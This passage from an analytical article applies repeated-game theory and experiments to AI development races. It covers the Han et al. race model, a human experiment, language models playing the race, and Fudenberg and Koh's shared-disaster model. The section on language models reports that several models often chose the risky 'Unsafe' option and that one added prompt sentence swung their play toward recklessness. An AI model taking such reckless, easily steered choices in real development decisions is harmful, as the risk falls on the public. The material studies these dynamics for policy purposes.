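Subjects learned two things at once, which explains the earlier disagreement. They learned to cooperate until a chosen round and defect from then on, which made early cooperation more common, but they also learned to choose an earlier round. In the easy eight-round games, among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated many more games. Some cooperation survived in the early rounds of the easy eight-round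 games even after 1,000 games, but in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%.

The length of a game seems to matter mainly because it raises the value of cooperation that succeeds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game (the middle rows of the table), grim trigger beats constant defection if the other player is at least 41% likely to play grim trigger too. First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the two games, although one has twice as many rounds. This counts against the idea that longer games produce more cooperation because people can't reason back through so many rounds. The same threshold is 19% for the easy eight-round game and would be only 8% for eight rounds with the insurers' payoffs, so the insurers' game is more favorable to restraint than any of the four.

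### Fixed and random endings compared

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of a known ending from the effect of length. His subjects were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In the others, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected lengths were also one, two and four rounds. The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in games of exactly four rounds and in games with an expected length of four, leaving out each subject's first three games.

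| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Four rounds expected, random ending | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

In the last round of games with a known ending, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games, where the rate was 9–10%. When the ending was random, the fourth round, like the first, could be followed by another, and more than three times as many people cooperated in it as in the known last round. Many of those who knew when the game would end also cooperated less from the start.

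Dal Bó compared two sets of payoffs at a continuation probability of 1/2. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least about 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

A known ending harms cooperation much less when players can respond almost at once. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) let 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, change their choice up to six or seven times a second. In 60-second games, subjects cooperated about two thirds of the time whether the ending was known or random. In 20-second games, they cooperated more with a known ending (63% of the time) than with a random one (52%). Cooperation still collapsed in the last few seconds before a known ending, but the collapse came later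 rather than earlier as subjects gained experience. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that defecting gains little when the response is almost immediate, and that short games of random length make it hard to learn which strategy pays. For firms, this makes the time it takes to detect a rival's defection as important as the date of the ending.

### A stricter benchmark

The insurers' threshold of 0.5 assumes that a firm is certain its rival will play grim trigger. Experimenters often use a stricter test, in which the rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Grim trigger is then at least as good as constant defection when:

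½ × R/(1 − δ) + ½ × [S + δP/(1 − δ)] ≥ ½ × [T + δP/(1 − δ)] + ½ × P/(1 − δ)

The terms in δP cancel, which leaves (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or:

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S) = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it passes this test. Unlike the ordinary threshold, the test depends on S. If a firm that held back alone lost 5 instead of earning 0, the benchmark would rise to 0.8.

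In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 games each, with continuation probabilities of 1/2 or 3/4 and three different rewards for mutual cooperation. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the share who cooperated in the first round fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% later. When cooperation could be an equilibrium but failed the stricter test, the share fell from 31% to 22%. When cooperation passed both tests, the share rose from 47% to 71%. One set of payoffs had thresholds of 0.4 and 0.61, close to the insurers' 0.5 and 0.6. With those payoffs, first-round cooperation over the whole session was 19% at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 61% at 3/4.

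Passing the stricter test still does not guarantee cooperation, which ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions that passed. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, 56% of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game when the game passed the test, compared with 16% when it did not.

For the insurers, whose effective discount factor is 0.923 a quarter, the test replaces 0.5 with 0.6 in the condition for a detection lag. This cuts the longest lag at which restraint passes from eight quarters to six. The confidence an insurer needs in its rival varies even more, depending on the lag. When each insurer notices a defection in the next quarter, restraint is worth trying if the rival is at least 4% likely to play grim trigger. That minimum rises to 23% with a lag of four quarters, because an insurer that has misjudged its rival earns S for a year before it finds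 out. It rises to 80% with a lag of eight, where restraint is barely possible in principle.

The subjects in these experiments were mainly students playing for small sums. Dal Bó's subjects earned $19 on average for about an hour, and the 2011 experiment paid $26. The survey found no robust link between cooperation and economics training, risk aversion, gender or patience in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, so using students may matter less than it seems. But the subjects decided alone and anonymously, knew the exact payoffs and saw every move. Executives answer to boards, can talk to each other and have far more reason to work out the endgame carefully. It isn't obvious whether these differences favour restraint.

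Inexperience may be the larger problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with the payoffs of one early experiment, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. AI companies will not get to repeat their rivalry fifteen times, so they may respond to the horizon as weakly as beginners do. Cooperation would then unravel more slowly before a known end, but it would also gain much less from an open one.

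### An expected endgame for AI

The experiments suggest that if rival AI companies all knew when a decisive system would arrive, restraint could last for a while and then collapse shortly before that date. The number of chances to respond before the date would matter more than the number of years. Companies that learn what their rivals are doing once a year and expect the end in four years are playing a four-round game, the kind in which cooperation was hardest to establish. A lag also makes the effective end earlier, since a company that needs a year to notice a defection can't punish one that happens in the last year.

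An uncertain end date is better for restraint than a known one, but only if the chance of continuing stays high enough, as in the insurers' calculation, where the risk of an ending is constant. Suppose the decisive system is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten quarters and certain to arrive by the tenth. Everybody then knows that the tenth quarter, if they reach it, is the last, so backward induction works as before. In practice, people seem to ignore distant limits. Subjects in games with random endings know that the experiment will be over that day, yet the survey found no sign that they cooperate less as the session nears its end.

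Rivals may also disagree about when the interaction will end, and none of these experiments gave the two players different beliefs about the date. The theory suggests that the effect depends on whether they know they disagree. Suppose one company is sure round 6 is the last, while the other expects no end at all. The first plans to defect in round 6. If the second knows this, it expects restraint in round 5 to earn it nothing in round 6, so it gains by defecting in round 5 unless it expects cooperation to resume later. The first can foresee that and defect in round 4. Both companies therefore act on the earlier date, even though one of them thinks it is wrong. If they keep their forecasts private, each may still think it likely enough that the other expects a long future, and that uncertainty can sustain restraint, much as in the reputation theory. A company that publicly predicts a decisive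 system within two years could therefore shorten its rivals' horizons even if they don't believe the forecast.

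## The AI race game: a model and its tests on people and language models

In these laboratory games, players earned nothing extra for being ahead at the end. An AI company might gain a lot from being ahead if the first to build a decisive system takes most of the profits that follow. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts such a prize at the end of a repeated game. Its model of an AI race appears to be the earliest built on repeated play.

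Two teams race to complete W development steps. In each round, each team plays Safe, which is restraint, or Unsafe, which is defection. A team that plays Safe pays a cost c and advances one step. A team that plays Unsafe pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is more than 1, so a team that always plays Unsafe needs only W/s rounds to finish. Each round, the teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which the teams split equally if they finish together.

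Playing Unsafe carries two risks. In each round, customers find out with probability p_fo, and the team then sells nothing that round while a Safe rival gets the whole market. A disaster may also destroy everything the team has earned. Its probability is p_r for a team that always plays Unsafe and half that for a team that plays Unsafe half the time. The table gives a team's payoff for one round, before the prize and any disaster.

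| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| **Team plays Unsafe** | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If customers never find out, then T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because P is higher than R. Two teams that both skip safety work share the same market as two teams that do it, but save the cost, so a defector whose rival retaliates still earns twice as much per round as under mutual restraint. Only the risk of disaster can make mutual restraint the better outcome.

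### Which strategies spread

The model has three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe ignore what the rival does. Conditionally Safe, which is tit for tat, plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, rather than assuming that teams work out their best strategy. A hundred teams race in pairs, and occasionally one team compares its average payoff per round with another's. The better the other team has done, the more likely the first is to adopt its strategy. Very rarely, a team tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculate what share of the time the population spends in each strategy.

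In a large population, strategy X tends to displace strategy Y if X's payoffs against X and Y add up to more than Y's payoffs against X and Y. This is the risk dominance test from the laboratory experiments, where a player assumes that a rival is equally likely to use either strategy.

### Short races and long races

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and a team that always plays Unsafe has a 60% chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the market benefit of 4, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million steps. The table shows average payoffs per round when customers never find out.

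| Strategy and rival | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe or Conditionally Safe, against either | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Always Unsafe, against Always Unsafe | 30.8 | 0.803 |
| Always Unsafe, against Always Safe | 60.96 | 0.966 |
| Always Unsafe, against Conditionally Safe | 60.80 | 0.806 |
| Always Safe, against Always Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conditionally Safe, against Always Unsafe | 1.98 | 2.00 |

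In the short race, an Always Unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds, so winning the whole prize is worth 150 a round. Against a Conditionally Safe rival, it also earns 2.4 from the market in the first round and 2 in each later round, an average of just over 2. It has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is about 0.4 × 152 = 60.8 a round. If the rival never retaliated, this would be 60.96. Retaliation reduces the defector's payoff by about a quarter of one percent.

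Retaliation has so little effect because it starts one round too late. From the second round on, the Conditionally Safe team also advances 1.5 steps per round, but it never makes up the half step it lost in the first, so the defector still takes the entire prize. Conditionally Safe scores 51.0 + 1.98 = 53.0 on the comparison and Always Unsafe scores 60.8 + 30.8 = 91.6, so Always Unsafe spreads, even though two teams that both play Safe would earn 51.0 each and two that both play Unsafe earn only 30.8 each.

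In the long race, Conditionally Safe scores 1.005 + 2.00 = 3.005 and Always Unsafe scores 0.806 + 0.803 = 1.609, so restraint spreads. Always Safe would still lose to Always Unsafe, by 1.605 to 1.769, so the result depends on reciprocity. Reciprocity works more by protecting the retaliator than by deterring the defector. Retaliation again takes only 0.16 a round from the defector, but it raises the retaliator's own payoff from 0.60 to 2.00, because a team that stops paying for safety wins back its half of the market.

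The general conditions follow from the same comparison. When the prize is so large that the market hardly matters, Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe if:

½ × B/W > (1 − p_r) × (s + s/2) × B/W

The left side is half the prize, which a Conditionally Safe team gets only against another Conditionally Safe team. On the right side, an Always Unsafe team wins s times as fast, getting the whole prize against a Conditionally Safe rival and half against another Always Unsafe team. The prize cancels, leaving p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% when s is 1.5. Always Safe has the same threshold, so copying the rival doesn't lower it. Both teams would be better off playing Safe whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%, so between 33% and 78% reciprocity fails to produce restraint that would benefit them both.

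When the race is so long that the prize hardly matters, Conditionally Safe can spread if the disaster risk is above 25%, while Always Safe needs a risk above 64%. Mutual restraint earns both teams more only when the risk is above 50%. Between 25% and 50%, Conditionally Safe can therefore spread even though both teams would earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range. But they measure welfare by the teams' own payoffs, so their advice doesn't apply to a technology whose disasters mostly hurt other people.

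### How far the result depends on the model

With these numbers, Conditionally Safe starts to win at about 2,860 steps, where the prize is worth 3.5 a step, slightly less than the market benefit. That figure is sensitive to a modelling choice by Han and colleagues, who apply no disaster risk to a Conditionally Safe team while it copies an Unsafe rival. If the team ran the same risk as its rival, Conditionally Safe would still win the million-step race, but it would start to win only at about 20,000 steps.

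The result depends on the size of the prize per step, so a longer race favours restraint only if the prize doesn't grow in proportion. A race that takes ten times as long for a prize ten times as large is no safer in this model. The mechanism differs from the one in the folk theorem, where more expected rounds give rivals more to lose from punishment. It also doesn't require anyone to be patient, since the model has no discount factor.

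A fixed number of steps would normally make restraint prone to unravelling, because a team could play Safe until the last step and then cut corners, finishing just ahead with almost none of the disaster risk. None of the three strategies does this, so the model leaves out the behaviour that ended cooperation in the finite laboratory games. The long-race result is therefore probably too favourable to restraint.

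The risk of being found out deters Unsafe teams only in long races. If there is a 50% chance of discovery in every round, Always Safe beats Always Unsafe in a long race even when there is no risk of disaster. In a short race the same chance has almost no effect, because an Unsafe team that is found out loses market income but keeps the prize. Han and colleagues found the same when customers kept avoiding that team in later rounds. Restraint is even harder to achieve in a short race with more competitors. With five teams, the disaster risk has to exceed 94% before restraint spreads, because a single Unsafe team can take the prize from the rest.

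In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) looked for a punishment that would work in short races. They noted that adding a conditional strategy did not improve safety there, unlike in ordinary repeated dilemmas. Instead, they let Safe teams slow an Unsafe rival at the expense of some of their own speed. A team might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. If the punisher loses as much speed as it takes from the rival, and cuts the rival's speed by three quarters, the disaster risk needed for restraint to spread falls from 78% to about 56%. If it stops the rival completely, the threshold falls to 33% and the whole range in which reciprocity failed disappears. Although the punisher doesn't win either, punishment delays or prevents the prize, which hurts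 the rival far more than losing some of the market does.

Such punishment can also suppress risks worth taking when disaster is unlikely. Rewards, which let Safe teams help each other go faster, avoided that problem but usually did less to reduce Unsafe play when the risks were not worth taking.

In the work described so far, every team is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the teams on networks instead. Unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races when a few teams had many competitors and most had few. A grid on which every team had four neighbours made almost no difference. The teams used only Always Safe and Always Unsafe, so they could not retaliate, and the improvement came from whom they imitated and competed with.

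### People in the race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on the original model, published an online experiment with people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants and analysed data from 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. Each round used the model's payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. The race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

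The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The players saw each other's choices and progress after every round.

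Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but those attitudes did not.

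The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. From the second round on, its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other groups. The difference was statistically significant without controls, but about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between groups were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude.

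The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the registered tests had failed. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simplest regression that includes the rival's last move, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. People in this race seem to reciprocate, as they do in ordinary repeated dilemmas. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate falls by about half and narrowly misses significance in a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs.

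The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to play Unsafe, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect was significant only when the regression included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Choosing Unsafe more often also moved players ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations, not causes.

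### Was it a social dilemma?

The payoffs over a whole race show a problem with the design. Two players who always choose Safe split the prize and each earn 1 in each of nine rounds, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59 per player. Two who always choose Unsafe each earn (1 − risk) × (50 + 18) = (1 − risk) × 68. The table gives the expected totals in each group.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Safe against Unsafe (S) |
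|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10% risk there is no social dilemma, because both players do better if both always choose Unsafe. Frequent Unsafe play in that group therefore can't count as a failure of cooperation. At 60% and 90%, a player whose rival always plays Safe would do worse by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe, so choosing between these two policies is a problem of trust. The race is a prisoner's dilemma between them only if the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups fell in that range.

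However, players could mix their choices, which brings the temptation back. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead. At a maximum risk of 60%, that choice has only a 7% chance of causing a setback and raises the expected total from 59 to about 103. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the expected total is about 99. The strongest temptation in this game is therefore to be very slightly less safe than the rival, and a company might be similarly tempted to trim its safety work by a ninth. Counting Unsafe choices doesn't distinguish this behaviour from general recklessness.

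The setback rule also protects the loser, because only the winner risks a setback. Suppose that the risk is 90%, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other is Conditionally Safe. Over nine rounds, the winner can expect about 11.8, while the loser gets 16.6. A player who sees that the rival is reckless is therefore better off staying slightly behind. Real competitors would have less reason to stay behind if one company's disaster also harmed the other.

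The more serious limitation for the question of horizons is that every group had the same stopping rule, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more restrained in a longer race. It also tested only the short-race case, since a prize of 100 over nine rounds is worth about 11 a round, nearly three times the market benefit. A second set of groups with a prize of 10, or with races ten times as long, would have tested the model's main prediction.

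A random ending also works differently here than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it supports cooperation because more rounds may follow. In this race, any round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the one that awards the prize. For a player level with the rival, moving half a step ahead in such a round is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, before allowing for a setback, while mutual restraint earns 1 unit. A higher chance of ending therefore strengthens the temptation to move ahead, as it did in the insurers' case with a prize.

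### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), Google (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Each model played ten races against a copy of itself at each level of risk.

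Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%. The next table breaks the rates down by maximum risk for the five language models with published figures. It also includes the prediction of an evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment. That model has a fourth strategy, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The figures for people leave out the first round.

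| Percentage of choices that were Unsafe | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The evolutionary model predicts a sudden change between 60% and 90% risk, but neither people nor any of these five language models showed one. The prediction assumes that players strongly favour whatever pays best. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that success hardly influenced imitation. The three Gemini models did play Safe more often as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano played Safe most of the time even at 10% risk, where two players both earn more if they always choose Unsafe.

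Claude Opus 5 did change suddenly, but at a different point. It chose Unsafe in essentially every decision at 10% risk and almost never at the higher levels. At 10% risk, two copies therefore ended up with 61.2 each, rather than the 59 they would have had if neither ever chose Unsafe. At the higher levels they ended up with 59 each, rather than the 27.2 or 6.8 they would have had if both always chose Unsafe. These results aren't evidence that Opus 5 can keep a rival from choosing Unsafe, because the rival was a copy that faced the same risk and made the same choices, so neither had to retaliate.

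The models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of the first five rounds, from people and models, into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three and every Opus 5 record fell into one of two. GPT-5-nano also reciprocated much less than people or Claude Sonnet 5 did. In a statistical model fitted to predict each Unsafe choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's restraint is close to unconditional, so a rival could exploit it.

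Pham and colleagues also tested races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. Han's theory predicts more Unsafe play as the number of players grows. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe play rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is weak evidence either way, because each combination of model, risk and group size had ten races and the payoff rule changes with the number of players.

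It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven main models may understand the game much better, but they did not take the same test. In another pilot with Qwen, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with arbitrary letters changed how it played, even though the payoffs were the same.

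### If AI systems decide whether to race

Companies that hand decisions about oversight or speed to AI systems might therefore get more restraint or less, depending on which system they use. If the models played against each other as they did in these experiments, GPT-5-nano would lose almost every race at 10% risk to Gemini 3 Flash, which always chose Unsafe at that risk level. A company whose system kept losing would probably replace it, so competition could remove the unconditionally safe systems first. But Pham and colleagues ran no races between different models, and a model might behave differently against an opponent that plays differently.

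Narrow, predictable behaviour could help restraint in one respect, by making companies less uncertain about their rivals. Under the risk dominance test, that uncertainty counts against restraint, and a company that knew its rival used Claude Opus 5 could be fairly sure of the rival's first move. Two companies using the same system might even coordinate without any threat, as the copies of Opus 5 did.

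That confidence would depend on the rival's instructions as well as its choice of model. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying how willing the company's executive was to take risks. The rate of Unsafe play rose by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano between the most cautious description and the boldest. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company could therefore make a restrained system reckless by editing a sentence that its rivals never see, so even a long record of restraint would give them little assurance about the next round.

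## Two firms that share a risk of disaster and can slow down or speed up

In the AI race game, a disaster destroyed the earnings of a team that had taken risks, but a Safe rival kept all of its own. A company that lost control of an advanced AI system might ruin its competitors as well. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of disaster in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

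At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The game has no finish line or prize. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances on its own at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. As long as neither firm's capability exceeds safety, no disaster can happen. Once either firm's capability exceeds safety, disaster can strike at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, with capability equal to safety.

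Four quantities decide what the firms do:

- α (alpha) is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β (beta) is the rate at which a firm's profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profit.
- The effective hazard summarises the danger of racing. The actual hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, may rise as capability pulls further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make an endless race from the safety line worth the same to the firms.

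A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. In the paper's numerical example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these values, one more unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's capability divides it by about 2.7.

### Two cutoffs and three regions

Suppose that the firms start level on the safety line and that the hazard above it is a constant λ (lambda). If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no danger. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster may cut them off. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth:

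Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − (α − β) + λ ≥ r − g(α − β), which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. Below this cutoff, the firms do not pace forever in any equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of the race by racing, whatever the other does.

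Whether racing is also an equilibrium depends on a higher cutoff. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, slowing to the safe pace means giving up growth of (1 − g)α, instead of the (1 − g)(α − β) it would give up if both slowed. In return, it escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. It therefore keeps racing if λ is at most (1 − g)α. Because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival, there is a range of λ where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

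In the example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same regions hold for the effective hazard when the actual hazard rises with capability:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not.

Pacing is worth 0.4 at any hazard, since it runs no risk. Racing is worth about 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3 and 0.345 at 0.9. The table also shows what happens if one firm paces forever and the other races forever, for comparison with the earlier games.

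| Constant hazard | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Race against a pacer (T) | Pace against a racer (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 0.6 and 0.9 but not at 1.2, where T has fallen below R, so a firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival never retaliated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual description of AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, whether that description is right depends on how dangerous the firms believe racing to be.

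In the top row, where the hazard is 0.3, the firms have no dilemma because both do better by racing. Yet a race at that hazard eventually ends in disaster, on average after 3.3 units of time. The firms accept this because they discount profits that far away almost to nothing and ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of the harm to society. This kind of self-restraint is therefore hardest to achieve when the danger is moderate, because such a danger is large enough to matter to the public but too small to change what the firms want.

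### Leads and late starts

A firm that is ahead has to give up its lead to pace, because its rival will race until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after drawing level, and 0.370 if the rival then joins it in pacing. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

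Even at a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety line will wait only if its lead is less than about 0.29, which corresponds to earning about 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a larger lead, it races and accepts the risk of disaster.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If they are level but already above the safety line, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the line. Firms that race from the line get that far above it in 0.12 units of time. After that, both would rather race forever than stop, even though both would have preferred pacing if they had started it a little earlier. This assumes that existing systems stay as dangerous during a pause as before. If most of the danger came from training new systems, a late pause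 would be more attractive.

Shared danger can also restrain a firm without any threat. Suppose one firm pauses. The other becomes the leader, and its speed alone then determines whether the two firms are in danger. If the hazard is high enough, the leader will prefer to let safety catch up, which also protects the firm that paused. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to find a minimum payoff for each firm in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, and from that they derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The proof requires r to be above α and g to be above one half, and the numerical example narrowly fails to meet these conditions.

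### Retaliation without a patience threshold

In the middle region, a firm would gain by racing if its rival never responded. Fudenberg and Koh show that grim trigger, which punishes racing with a permanent race, can deter it. They prove that two firms level on the safety line can sustain permanent pacing in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every level of capability they will pass through, each values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing.

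This result holds for more general profits than the exponential formula if three conditions are met. More capability must raise a firm's own profit by a proportion of at least α per unit, a rival's capability must never raise it, and the hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α. The limit on the hazard makes the threat of punishment credible, because if racing were more dangerous, a firm that was ahead might prefer to slow down rather than carry it out.

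The condition sets no minimum level of patience, unlike the lenders' δ ≥ 0.5. The lenders need a minimum because a defector collects T for a whole round before anyone can respond. Here the rival sees a change of speed at once and matches it, so a defector only moves both firms from pacing to racing. This fits the laboratory games in which people could respond several times a second, where cooperation survived much better than usual even when players knew when the game would end.

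When the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. The firms' expected profit, allowing for the chance that disaster has already ended it, grows at g(α − β) under pacing and at α − β − λ under racing. The option with the higher growth rate gives more expected profit at every date after the start, so patient and impatient owners rank the two options the same way. Patience would matter only if one option were better early and the other better later.

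A rising hazard creates such a trade-off. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is zero on the safety line and increases by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above it. Racing then gives higher expected profits for the first 0.31 units of time and lower ones afterwards. At r = 3 the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. Halving the firms' impatience to r = 1.5 would raise the effective hazard to about 1.26, and racing in all circumstances would no longer be an equilibrium. Doubling their impatience to r = 6 would lower it to about 0.53, barely enough for pacing. A rising hazard seems the more realistic assumption for AI, so patience probably does matter. Unlike in the ordinary repeated game, it makes firms care about the danger itself as well as about the rival's retaliation.

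Retaliation can also support outcomes that are worse for everyone else. When the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms cooperate by taking turns racing above the safety line. One races while the other waits, and any departure from this pattern starts a permanent race. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing. Two insurers that took turns dropping human review would be doing much the same.

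### How long a secret race can last

AI companies have internal models that their rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, endangers nobody and stays hidden. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and the lead never closes once both are racing at full speed. In the insurers' case, this kind of lasting lead weakened restraint most.

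To find the longest lag that pacing survives, start the clock when the defector deploys its first faster-built model. For a time L, the models that its rival deploys still follow the old pace. During this time the defector's profit grows at α − gβ, while discounting and danger together reduce its value at r + λ. The net rate of decline is:

a = r + λ − α + gβ

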